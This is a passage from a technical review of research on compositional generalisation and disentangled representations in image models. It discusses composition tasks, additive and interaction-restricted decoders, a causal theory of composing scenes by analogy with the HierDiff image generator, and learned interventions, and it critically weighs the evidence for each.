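Plain reconstruction may put too little pressure on a network to recombine factors. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a composition task. The model receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", which means it must redraw the first picture with the shape of the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

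| Test | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The task led to fairly disentangled codes, but the pattern of success and failure stayed the same.

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 learning approaches on interpolation, composition and extrapolation, which bears on whether autoencoders were a special case. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reports that these approaches had moderate success on some artificial pictures, such as 3dshapes, but did much worse on more realistic pictures and harder tests. These are all older results from small models.

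### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

The experiment with the perfect code showed that decoders can fail on their own. In their 2022 paper, Montero and colleagues asked whether encoders fail too, putting an unfamiliar square in the wrong part of the code.

They used the composition task again, with an explicit rule for combining the two codes:

$$z_{\text{out}} = (1 - c) \odot z_{\text{first}} + c \odot z_{\text{second}} .$$

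The symbol $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $c$ selects which coordinates to copy. If the first picture has the code $(0.2,\ 0.9)$ for shape and position, the second has $(0.7,\ 0.1)$ and the instruction is "shape", then $c = (1, 0)$ and the result is $(0.7,\ 0.9)$. Copying a coordinate that mixed the two factors would also move the shape, so the task favours a disentangled code. Montero and colleagues focused on models whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95.

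The training data excluded squares on the right from dSprites and pill-shaped objects in blues and purples from 3dshapes. It also excluded cylinders in one half of the vertical range from MPI3D, which contains pictures of objects held by a robot arm. The encoders encoded the missing combinations wrongly in all three cases. On dSprites and 3dshapes, the codes for these pictures shifted towards codes the model had used in training. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller but the codes were more scattered. The models mostly got the position or colour right and the shape wrong.

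Montero and colleagues ran two further experiments to test the encoder separately. In one, they trained encoders with labels to output the true factors, without a decoder. In the other, they trained a complete model on all the pictures, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder with some combinations missing. The encoders failed on unseen combinations in both experiments.

The identifiability theorems allow such failures, because they constrain an encoder only on the training support.

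### Factors that share pixels

In 2019, Watters and colleagues reported that a model with a spatial broadcast decoder did generalise on pictures of a single circle. This decoder copies the code to every pixel and adds the pixel's coordinates. Montero and colleagues reproduced the result, and their encoder correctly placed circles from the middle of the picture, a region missing from training. But the same design failed when the pictures contained triangles and squares and only one of the two shapes was missing from the middle of the training pictures.

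They suggest that generalisation depends crucially on whether the two factors interact. In 3dshapes, floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own part of the picture. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. A pixel may belong to a square when the square is in one position and to the background when it is in another, so the effect of shape depends on position.

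To test this, they removed certain pairings of floor and wall colour from 3dshapes, and cylinders and spheres against a salmon-coloured background from MPI3D. The models now reconstructed the missing combinations correctly, and the encoders placed them in the correct positions in the latent space. Two newer kinds of autoencoder still had difficulty with interacting factors. CascadeVAE, which has separate discrete coordinates for factors such as shape, failed on squares on the right. A model based on Lie groups, which describe continuous transformations, succeeded with floor and wall colours but failed when the missing factors interacted.

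Success on new combinations can mean that a model has learned how factors combine, or only that the experimenters chose factors it never had to combine. This ambiguity helps explain the earlier disagreement in the literature. Later theorems specify conditions under which composition must succeed.

### How later layers mix separate factors

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, investigated why a decoder fails even with a perfect code. Their network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and has to draw a blurred dot at that position. The brightness of the pixel at $(i, j)$ should be

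$$e^{-\frac{(i-x)^2 + (j-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}} = e^{-\frac{(i-x)^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot e^{-\frac{(j-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}},$$

which is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. Training included every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no dots in a large square in the middle of the picture. In other runs, the missing region was in a corner.

Separate input units encoded $x$ and $y$, so the input was disentangled by construction. Liang and colleagues tried several encodings, including a single unit per coordinate whose activity rises with the coordinate's value, and a row of units that respond to nearby values. All the networks largely failed in the missing region, typically drawing several dots instead of one.

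The extra dots show what the network had learned. Asked for a dot at $(14, 14)$, it blended training pictures that had the right $x$ with others that had the right $y$. Liang and colleagues describe this with an idealised measure of similarity between two positions,

$$K = \kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x \kappa_y ,$$

where $\kappa_x$ is 1 if the two $x$ values are equal and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $\kappa_y$. A training picture at $(14, 3)$ has a similarity of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ to the requested one, and so does a picture at $(3, 14)$. An exact match would also score only $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. A network that works this way treats sharing one coordinate as being as good as sharing both, whereas the correct dot requires both at once. The similarities between the pictures that the network drew agreed with this pattern.

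To see what happened inside the network, they measured how each layer responds to small changes in the coordinates. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activity with respect to $x$ and $y$, and $g = J^\top J$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|} .$$

The score is 1 if moving the dot sideways and moving it up change the activity in perpendicular directions, and 0.5, the minimum, if both movements have the same effect. The correct pictures score 1 away from the edges, because the two movements of a round dot change the pixels in perpendicular directions. So the task doesn't require any mixing. But in the trained networks the scores fell gradually from layer to layer, and the layers distorted the missing region in particular.

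This evidence is correlational, since the mixing could be a by-product of whatever causes the failure. The remedies Liang and colleagues tested are more informative because they changed the internal representation, and the networks then generalised.

### Two remedies for the dot task

The first remedy changes the architecture. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ receives its own learned image of the same size as the output, and later layers combine the two selected images. Liang and colleagues write each learned image as a matrix

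$$W_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \lambda^{(n)} v_i^{(n)} u_j^{(n)}$$

and add two penalties. One penalises the entropy of the normalised squares of the $\lambda^{(n)}$, which is zero when a single term does all the work and $\log 2$ when two terms contribute equally. The other penalises variation within the vectors $v^{(n)}$ and $u^{(n)}$. A stripe across the whole picture suits both penalties. It needs only one term, and one of its two vectors is constant. A constant vector also carries the stripe through the region where the network has never seen a dot.

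Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones. The entropy penalty alone reduced the error on missing positions slightly. The variation penalty alone reduced it a lot but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the lowest error on missing positions and kept the error on familiar positions low. The special architecture was therefore not enough without the penalties.

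The second remedy changes the training data. Liang and colleagues included pictures of complete stripes, each showing one coordinate while the other was switched off. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign at positions in the missing region, because it added the two stripes instead of multiplying them. When the training set also included a small number of ordinary dots from outside that region, the network drew proper dots inside it.

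Training on stripes as well as dots required much less data. To place the dot correctly in 90 per cent of cases, a network trained only on dots needed a number of pictures that grew roughly with the cube of the picture's width $N$. A network trained on both needed only about $2N$ stripes and $7N$ dots, so its data requirement grew in proportion to the width.

Both remedies express each factor in the space of the output pixels before the network combines them. This may also explain why the spatial broadcast decoder worked for circles, since it gives every pixel its own coordinates. But the remedies depend on knowing the factors, and not every factor can be drawn separately. A stripe can show only $x$, but any drawing of a square also shows its size. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the task is a toy problem and do not claim that their approach will work everywhere.

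### Separate networks for separate attributes

The strongest evidence for disentanglement comes from Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They trained more than 5,000 models to name the attributes of objects in pictures. Most were standard image classifiers that share layers across all attributes. The exception, which they call explicitly disentangled, has a complete, separate network for each attribute, so the network for shape never receives an error signal about colour.

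They also introduced a measure of difficulty, $c$, the number of attributes that the least familiar test picture shares with its closest training picture. Suppose objects vary in size, colour and position. At $c = 2$, training excludes only objects that are large, red and far away all at once. At $c = 1$, it also excludes objects with any two of these properties, so a large red object is new even if it is nearby. At $c = 0$, some values never appear in training, so this level tests extrapolation. Camposampiero and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to keep about 60 per cent of the pictures in training at every level, so differences between levels do not simply reflect the amount of data.

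By this measure, Schott and colleagues' composition tests were fairly mild, because they withheld only one corner of the space of combinations from training. A test picture could share all but one of its attributes with a training picture.

The table gives accuracy on new combinations, measured as the percentage of answers that get every tested attribute right. The first two columns of results are averages over tests that each removed combinations of one pair of attributes. The last two columns come from the test at $c = 1$, which removed combinations of all pairs together. I-RAVEN contains panels from Raven-style puzzles, Cars3D contains rendered cars, and CLEVR contains rendered solids.

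| Pictures | Best shared network, one pair | Separate networks, one pair | ResNet-18, all pairs | Separate networks, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 18 | 84 | 21 | 61 |
| I-RAVEN | 69 | 100 | 11 | 76 |
| 3dshapes | 94 | 97 | 85 | 96 |
| Cars3D | 61 | 73 | 34 | 47 |
| MPI3D | 50 | 65 | 42 | 71 |
| CLEVR | not tested | not tested | 25 | 54 |

The separate networks scored higher than the shared networks on every set of pictures and on almost every pair of attributes. The comparison in the first two columns even favours the shared networks, because it uses the best of many, picked after the fact. On dSprites, where the only pair tested was shape and size, most shared networks scored exactly zero. The separate networks averaged 84 per cent there, but with a standard error of 16 over five runs, so at least one run must have scored poorly. The same pair was difficult in other sets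 of pictures too, possibly because shape and size interact.

Using a whole network for each attribute multiplies the number of parameters, but size alone does not seem to explain the advantage. On 3dshapes, ResNet-18 reached 90 per cent in the tests with one pair, while the much larger ResNet-152 reached only 69 per cent. Training up to 240 times longer did not help in the cases tested, and pretraining on ordinary photographs usually lowered performance, although much larger pretrained encoders may behave differently.

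The separate networks also use an output code that gives neighbouring values of an attribute similar targets. The code made little difference on most image datasets but clearly raised accuracy on dSprites, so part of the large gain there comes from the code rather than from using separate networks.

Camposampiero and colleagues also built a smaller version, the Attribute Invariant Network. Its first layer has separate weights for each attribute, and the remaining layers share weights across attributes but process each attribute's signal separately. This design increased the number of parameters by 6 to 16 per cent and raised accuracy at $c = 1$ by an average of 23 percentage points over ResNet-18. On CLEVR, it matched the fully separate networks at 54 per cent. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the signals separate, even when most layers share weights.

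### Why the two findings are compatible

Liang and colleagues found that perfectly separate inputs did not help, while Camposampiero and colleagues found that separation helped a great deal. The main difference is how far the separation extends through the model. In the dot task, $x$ and $y$ were separate at the input, but later layers could mix them. In the explicitly disentangled classifier, the signals for shape and colour never mix.

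The tasks also differ in whether the factors must be combined. A classifier can identify the shape without the position, so its ideal shape network ignores position. A decoder that draws a square on the right needs both factors to determine each pixel. If the factors interact, the decoder cannot keep them fully separate. It can only delay combining them until each has a suitable form, such as the stripes in the dot task.

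The labelled encoders in the 2022 study by Montero and colleagues fit this account. Their outputs were disentangled by definition but shared the earlier layers, and the encoders failed as the shared classifiers did.

Missing combinations also create misleading correlations between factors. If squares never appear on the right, a third of the shapes on the left are squares and none on the right are. A network can then use position as evidence about shape, and no training picture will contradict it. Shared layers make this easier because they have to encode position anyway. A separate shape network does not have to, but it still receives the whole picture and could learn the same shortcut. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore do not claim that separate networks guarantee independence between attributes. Such networks scored only 47 per cent on Cars3D, and at $c = 0$ they failed as completely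 as all the others.

The classifier also had labels for every attribute. Its success shows that building an architecture around known factors helps, but not that a code learned without labels would bring the same benefit.

### Building the combination into the architecture

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, address interacting factors directly. They represent an object as a sum of bindings between roles, such as colour, and fillers, such as red:

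$$O = \sum_j r_j \otimes f_j .$$

The product $r \otimes f$ is a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $r$ with an entry of $f$. If the roles colour and shape are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, red is $(1, 0, 0)$ and square is $(0, 1, 0)$, then a red square is

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by the colour role returns the first row, which is red. The attention mechanism uses such operations to find an object, extract one of its fillers and bind that filler to a role in a new object. It can give one object the colour of another by subtracting the old colour binding and adding the new one, whatever the object's shape.

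The experiments tested a single new layer on a version of the composition task by Montero and colleagues. Training excluded large objects on the right, squares on the right, or red squares. Some experiments also made factors interact by adding a component that depended on two factors at once, so changing the colour also required changing this component. Over five runs, the new layer had a lower error on the excluded combinations than a single layer of ordinary attention or of a residual network, whether or not the factors interacted.

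However, the network received the true factors as ready-made vectors and never saw a picture. The interaction is also quite different from the one between shape and position in an image, since the colour and the shape remain available in clean form next to the mixed component. For shape and colour, that component is

$$f[k] = \sum_{i,j} f_{\text{shape}}[i]\, M[k, i, j]\, f_{\text{colour}}[j],$$

where $M$ holds random numbers. Because shape and colour each have a single non-zero entry, the formula just looks up a list of random numbers for each pair. If these numbers are independent, nothing in training reveals the list for red squares, so no model could work it out when neither input is a red square. In that test, the lower error cannot mean that the layer had learned the interaction. This objection does not apply to the interaction between scale and position, which is a normalised sum of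 two known vectors.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz note that the advantage may disappear when several layers are stacked. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that a network with built-in operations for replacing one factor generalises better than one that has to learn those operations.

### Whether disentanglement is necessary or sufficient

A disentangled code is not sufficient for compositional generalisation. The decoders tested by Montero and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues had perfect codes and still failed to generalise, so better recovery of the factors could not have helped. These failures involved particular architectures and interacting factors, but they are still counterexamples to the claim that a disentangled code is sufficient.

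It is harder to decide whether disentanglement is necessary. On easy tests it clearly isn't, since entangled autoencoders reconstructed the missing ellipses as well as disentangled ones, and sometimes better. Most of the shared networks in the study by Camposampiero and colleagues scored between 79 and 100 per cent on dSprites at $c = 2$. A model can pass such a test with a code that merges two attributes, as long as training included that pair.

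At $c = 1$ this route is unavailable, because each missing pair is new, and explicit separation helped most. Some shared networks still did well. On 3dshapes, the best reached 88 per cent, compared with 96 for separate networks. On dSprites, one DenseNet averaged 56 per cent, close to the 61 per cent for separate networks, though its runs varied widely. These networks had no built-in separation but might have developed it during training, and the accuracy scores cannot rule this out. Checking this would require measuring how well the successful networks separate the factors internally, on both missing and familiar combinations.

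## Composing new scenes by analogy: a causal theory and an image generator

Identifiability theorems constrain a model only on the training support, so guaranteeing correct pictures for unseen combinations requires a further assumption about how the factors combine. Earlier theorems restrict the formula that turns factors into pixels. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its assumption on how people make analogies. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can picture it by thinking of a chicken eating rice, since both birds have beaks.

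### One missing combination

Suppose a picture may contain a ball, a cube, both or neither, and consider one pixel that either object would cover. Let $d_1 = 1$ if the ball is present and $d_2 = 1$ if the cube is. The pixel has brightness 0.2 in an empty picture, 0.8 with the ball and 0.6 with the cube. No training picture contains both. Every function that fits these three values has the form

$$f(d_1, d_2) = 0.2 + 0.6\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 + e\,d_1 d_2 .$$

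The last term is zero in all training pictures, so any value of $e$ fits the data equally well. Models with $e = 0$ and $e = -0.4$ use the same perfectly disentangled code but draw the missing picture differently. More pictures of the same three kinds would not determine $e$, and neither would a better contrastive loss.

### Adding up separate effects

The simplest assumption is that $e$ is zero for every pixel. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders of the form

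$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B),$$

where each $z_B$ is a separate group of factors, such as the position of one object. For the ball and the cube, this fills the missing cell with

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0).$$

For continuous factors, the same restriction also helps to recover the groups. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $z_1^2$, and a rotated code stores $u$ and $v$ with $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$. The brightness is then $u^2/2 + uv + v^2/2$, and an additive decoder cannot produce the term $uv$. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that if an additive model perfectly reconstructs the training pictures, it recovers each group as a block and correctly draws every new combination of familiar group values. The theorem needs no pairs or interventions, and the factors may depend on one another. It requires a connected training support and a sufficiently nonlinear true decoder, because a linear one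 would never produce terms such as $uv$.

They tested this on pictures of two balls that move up and down. The training set had no pictures with both balls in the upper half. They scored recovery with a rank-based version of the MCC, which does not penalise a curved relation between a factor and its coordinate. Over ten runs, the additive decoder averaged 0.92 on familiar pictures and 0.90 on the missing ones, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for an ordinary decoder. The additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, which the ordinary decoder could not.

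If the effects multiply, their logarithms add. So in the dot task of Liang and colleagues, a decoder given the true coordinates would fill the missing square correctly if it added the effects of $x$ and $y$ on a logarithmic scale.

Addition fails when one object hides another. In the example with the ball and the cube, it gives a brightness of $0.8 + 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.2$, brighter than white if white is 1. If the ball is in front, the true brightness is 0.8. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that additive decoders cannot represent such pictures, and removed these pictures from the data set in which the balls move in two dimensions.

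### Allowing limited interaction

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the assumption. Their principle is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. A car's front half cannot move without its back half, but the car can move without changing the street. They measure complexity with derivatives. If two factors affect different pixels, they do not interact at all. If their effects add, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial z_1 \partial z_2$ is zero. At the next level, the mixed derivative may be non-zero but must be constant, so a pixel can have the form

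$$f(z_1, z_2) = a(z_1) + b(z_2) + c\,z_1 z_2 .$$

This may look like the undetermined term $e\,d_1 d_2$ again, but with continuous factors the training pictures reveal $c$. Take four scenes at the corners of a small rectangle inside the training support, with sides $h$ and $k$. Then

$$f(z_1{+}h, z_2{+}k) - f(z_1{+}h, z_2) - f(z_1, z_2{+}k) + f(z_1, z_2) = c\,hk .$$

If both sides of the rectangle are 0.1 and the left-hand side of the equation is 0.005, then $c = 0.5$. The prediction for the missing scene $(0.9, 0.9)$ is then the additive answer from $(0.9, 0.1)$, $(0.1, 0.9)$ and $(0.1, 0.1)$, plus $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. With binary factors, $c$ cannot be estimated this way because the only rectangle includes the missing scene.

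Brady and colleagues proved that if a model with interactions of this kind separates the concepts on the training support, it also separates them in every new combination of familiar values. The result covers some simple interactions between objects, but not occlusion with sharp edges, where a pixel switches from one object to the other. Their experiments tested only whether a model separates objects in familiar kinds of scene. Adding a penalty on interactions to a standard variational autoencoder raised the separation score from 92.6 to 93.6 on simple shapes and left it almost unchanged on rendered solids, at 96.5 against 96.6.

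*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys other restrictions that allow predictions about unseen conditions. For example, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) handle combinations of interventions by assuming, among other things, that only a few interaction terms are non-zero.

All these restrictions apply to decoders. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that building a similar restriction into an encoder is generally infeasible. A decoder's restriction refers to the coordinates of the code, which are the same for familiar and new combinations, but the matching restriction on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible pictures, including those the encoder has never seen.

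The tests used photorealistic renderings of animals against various backgrounds. Encoders trained from scratch with labels named everything correctly in at least 99.8 per cent of familiar pictures, but in fewer than 0.01 per cent of pictures with a new pairing of animal and background. An encoder trained as part of an autoencoder reached 7.9 per cent on the new pairings. When the pictures instead showed a new pair of animals that did not overlap, all the encoders scored between 96 and 100 per cent.

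Accuracy on new backgrounds rose considerably when the decoder generated new combinations and the encoder trained on them. It rose further when the model adjusted each test picture's code until the decoder reproduced the picture. Brady and colleagues describe the polynomial class as the largest for which anyone has proved that fitting a function on familiar combinations determines its values on the others.

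### The peacock and the chicken

Kong and colleagues leave the form of the interactions open and restrict which new combinations a model has to handle. Their model is a hierarchy. A text description $d$ lists the high-level concepts in a picture, such as a peacock or rice. These concepts generate lower-level ones, such as a beak or a tail, and the lowest level generates the pixels. Each variable $z$ follows its own equation

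$$z := g_z(\mathrm{Pa}(z), \epsilon_z),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(z)$ are its parents in the causal graph and $\epsilon_z$ is independent noise. The function $g_z$ is a causal module in the sense of Schölkopf and colleagues, so it stays the same in every scene.

Suppose the training pictures show peacocks without rice and chickens eating rice. The table follows the example used by Kong and colleagues.

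| Variable | Parents | Training pictures that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tail | Peacock | Peacocks without rice |
| Beak | Peacock, chicken | Peacocks without rice |
| Pecking | Beak, rice | Chickens eating rice |

No training picture contains the whole scene, but each module has received suitable inputs in some training picture. The composition theorem generalises this. A new combination $d$ is composable, meaning that the training data determine how to generate it, if for every latent variable $z$ there is a training combination $\tilde d$ such that

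$$\mathrm{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid d) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z) \mid \tilde d).$$

In words, all values that the parents of $z$ can take in the new scene must also be possible in a single kind of training scene, though this kind can differ between variables. The proof is that two models that agree on all training combinations have the same function $g_z$ wherever its inputs occurred in training, so they also agree on a new scene that needs no other inputs. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the same notion of composability to reasoning in language models.

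The condition is demanding. If chickens' beaks are 1 to 3 centimetres long and peacocks' beaks are 2 to 3, the pecking module transfers. If some peacocks' beaks are 4 centimetres long, the theorem gives no guarantee, because no training picture shows how such a beak picks up rice. The theorem therefore covers new combinations but not extrapolation. If the graph had a variable with "peacock" and "rice" as direct parents, the missing cell would be as undetermined as in the example with the ball and the cube.

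The same problem can arise in the last step, from the lowest level of latent variables to the pixels. The theorem states its condition only for the latent variables, but the condition must hold for this step too. If a pixel depended on both the tail and the pecking, no training picture would cover that combination of inputs.

This is why Kong and colleagues stress sparse graphs, in which each variable has few parents. Training must include the pattern of inputs that the new scene requires, and a variable with ten parents, each present or absent, has 1,024 possible patterns, compared with four for a variable with two parents.

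They also write that the peacock scene is possible "if and only if" the model has learned the module from another example, but the theorem proves only the "if" part, and its condition is not necessary. Suppose the training pictures show chickens with beaks of 1 to 2 centimetres and ducks with beaks of 2 to 3 centimetres, all eating rice, while peacocks' beaks are 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres long. The theorem requires a single kind of training scene to cover all peacocks. Neither kind does, but together they determine the pecking module for every peacock. Additive decoders can also draw combinations for which the condition fails.

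In Gentner's terms, this is an analogy between very similar things. The relation of pecking transfers from one bird to another only because both have similar beaks. The theorem does not cover more distant analogies, such as that between the atom and the solar system.

### Learning the hierarchy from captions

The composition theorem assumes that a model has already found the right modules. In a second theorem, Kong and colleagues prove that captioned pictures can identify every latent variable component-wise, as well as the causal graph, under four conditions:

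- Each level of the hierarchy, together with noise, determines the picture through a smooth and invertible map.
- The density of each level given the one above it is smooth.
- The variables on one level are independent of each other given the level above.
- The level above changes the distributions of these variables in enough different ways.

For a level with $n$ variables, the last condition uses the vector

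$$w = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_n},\ \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_n^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of the level given the one above it. There must be $2n+1$ settings of the level above for which the $2n$ differences between $w$ at one setting and $w$ at each of the others are linearly independent. If the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, the second derivatives stay the same and the condition fails.

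The proof identifies the variables from the top down. It uses the caption as the extra observed variable in the theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues to identify the high-level concepts. These concepts then serve as the extra variable for the next level, and so on. Once all the variables are identified, a standard causal discovery algorithm can find the graph from their statistical dependencies.

As stated, the two theorems are hard to combine. In the model, an absent concept has a constant value, so its distribution has no smooth density, and the second condition can hold only for pictures that contain every concept. But the composition theorem is meant for training sets in which some concepts never occur together. Considering only the concepts present in each picture might fix this, but the published proof does not do so. Even then, captions that only record whether a concept is present would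 not vary enough, because by the count of vectors above they would have to distinguish at least three varieties of each concept.

### HierDiff

Kong and colleagues used these ideas to build HierDiff, a diffusion model that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Very noisy images show only the broad content of a scene, and details appear as the noise is removed, so the steps roughly correspond to the levels of the hierarchy.

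Diffusion models usually receive the same prompt at every step. In HierDiff, a language model first splits the prompt into three local descriptions of different objects. The generator then mixes the guidance from the whole prompt with that from the local descriptions:

$$A_t = (1 - s(t))\,A_{\text{whole}} + \frac{s(t)}{3} \sum_{m=1}^{3} A_{\text{local}}^{(m)} .$$

Each $A$ is the output of an attention layer that connects the text to regions of the picture. The weight on the local descriptions, $s(t)$, follows a cosine curve from 0 at the noisiest step to 1 at the last, and is already 0.71 halfway through. To encourage a sparse graph, a penalty during training discourages the local descriptions from attending to the same regions.

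Kong and colleagues fine-tuned HierDiff from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and tested it on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 long prompts. One prompt describes a pineapple on a table with one bottle of beer to its left and two to its right. HierDiff scored 79.28, compared with 63.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 74.91 for ELLA, an earlier method that also gives a diffusion model a stronger text encoder.

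The two new components account for less than half of the gain over ELLA. The table shows four of the benchmark's five sub-scores, and those for the HierDiff versions are averages over three runs.

| Sub-score | ELLA | Neither component | Local descriptions, no penalty | HierDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 84.03 | 85.15 | 83.09 | 85.77 |
| Entity | 84.61 | 84.95 | 86.44 | 85.15 |
| Relation | 84.03 | 86.29 | 87.14 | 86.82 |
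| Other | 80.79 | 85.64 | 85.56 | 87.77 |

The version with neither component beats ELLA on all five sub-scores and accounts for 63 to 81 per cent of the improvement on each. That share probably comes from the training data or other details of the fine-tuning.

The local descriptions raised the entity and relation scores, which are the most relevant to combining concepts. Adding the sparsity penalty lowered both, although it raised the global and "other" scores. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the results do not refute the theory, but they do not support the claim that sparsity helps composition either.

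Kong and colleagues also applied the method to SANA-1.5, a newer diffusion model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its score rose from 84.7 to 84.9 after 20,000 further training steps. FLUX-schnell, another large model, scored 84.8. The method can therefore be applied to a larger model without lowering its score, but a gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence that it helps.

### From the theorem to the benchmark

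A test of the composition theorem would withhold certain combinations from training, check that the theorem's condition holds for them, and compare the generated pictures with the correct ones. DPG-Bench does none of this. Its prompts are long and sometimes odd, but nobody excluded their combinations from the training data, and Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures before the fine-tuning. A high score may therefore reflect better handling of long prompts, even if none of the combinations were new.

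The experiments also don't test whether HierDiff recovered the latent factors or the graph. Kong and colleagues concede that this is difficult with real pictures, where nobody knows the true graph, but they could have used synthetic pictures with known factors.

The sparsity penalty is also a doubtful stand-in for sparsity in the theorem, which means that each variable has few parents. The penalty instead reduces the overlap between regions of the picture, but a beak and the rice it picks up have to meet somewhere. The language model is even instructed to describe the parts of the scene without interactions between them. In one example, a peacock eating ice cream becomes a peacock "in the act of eating" and, separately, a serving of ice cream that is visibly shrinking. The method thus tries to keep the parts of a scene from interacting, although the theory explains how an interaction transfers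 from one scene to another. In one scene with many overlapping objects, the generator left out the herbs, which Kong and colleagues attribute to extreme sparsity.

### Composing learned interventions

*Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) has a less ambitious theory but a more direct test. The method trains on one ordinary collection of pictures and on further collections, each produced by intervening on one concept. It generates a new combination by applying two learned interventions at once.

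They insert a "context module" between the encoder and decoder of an existing model. Inside it, the concepts $c$ follow a linear structural causal model, solved for the noise:

$$c = A_0\,\varepsilon .$$

The module learns a separate version of the matrix for each intervention. Intervening on a concept removes the influence of that concept's causes and replaces the entries through which its own noise acts. Each intervention changes a different part of the matrix, so the module can combine two interventions even though it never trained on the pair. It does not learn the causal graph, because the solved form of the equations does not show which concept causes which.

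In one experiment with the teapot pictures of Zimmermann and colleagues, the ordinary collection had object and background colours between orange and green. One intervention shifted the background to colours between blue and red, and another did the same for the object. The model then had to generate pictures with both shifts. Markham and colleagues compared these with real pictures of the withheld combination, using a distance that is zero if the two sets have identical distributions. They also used pictures of simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation can each be changed. The table gives the distances for the withheld combinations.

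| Model | Shapes, independent concepts | Shapes, dependent concepts | Teapots |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context module, trained from scratch | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| With context module, fine-tuned | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| Same base model, all collections pooled | 0.248 | 0.212 | 0.056 |

The module clearly helped on the simple shapes. Single interventions there had an average distance of 0.063 with independent concepts and 0.116 with dependent ones, and the distance for combinations was not much larger. On the teapots, the module did only slightly better than the pooled model, and the fine-tuned version did worse than the pooled model. The distance for combinations on the teapots was 0.051, more than three times the 0.014 for single interventions.

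The pooled model is a weak baseline because it has no mechanism for applying a chosen intervention. A comparison with an ordinary decoder that takes the name of each intervention as an input would better test whether the causal structure matters. Still, this experiment tests combinations that were left out of training, unlike the experiments with HierDiff.

Markham and colleagues also prove an identifiability theorem, which guarantees that the concepts' distribution and their linear representations in the model's code can be recovered if there is an intervention on each concept. But they do not restrict the form of the decoder, so when combined interventions produce codes outside the training support, the decoder can produce the wrong image, just as the model with the unknown $e$ can. The good results on simple shapes must therefore depend partly on how the networks happen to generalise.

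Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, close this gap for a simpler model by making the new combination rare in training instead of absent. Bryon Aragam also worked on the context module. With two factors, the training data come from three collections in which the factors are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and means $(0,0)$, $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$. The task is to generate data whose factors have means $(a,a)$. Gaussian variables can take any value, so scenes near $(a,a)$ occur in training, but very rarely. For $a = 4$, the second collection's density at $(4,4)$ is $e^{-8}$, or about one three-thousandth, of its peak.

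In principle, unlimited training data would determine the decoder everywhere, without any need for additive effects. For a finite sample, Aragam and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the distribution generated by a standard type of network that fits the data nearly as well as possible. With $d$ factors, about $d$ collections are enough to generate all $2^d$ combinations of shifts. The theorem requires a decoder that stretches or compresses distances by no more than a fixed ratio. It also assumes that an observation has as many dimensions as there are factors, but even a small picture has thousands of pixels.

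## What pretrained image encoders need in order to handle new combinations

Theorems on additive decoders and causal modules show that a model can handle new combinations under an assumption about how images are generated. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assume that a model already handles every new combination and ask what its representations must look like.

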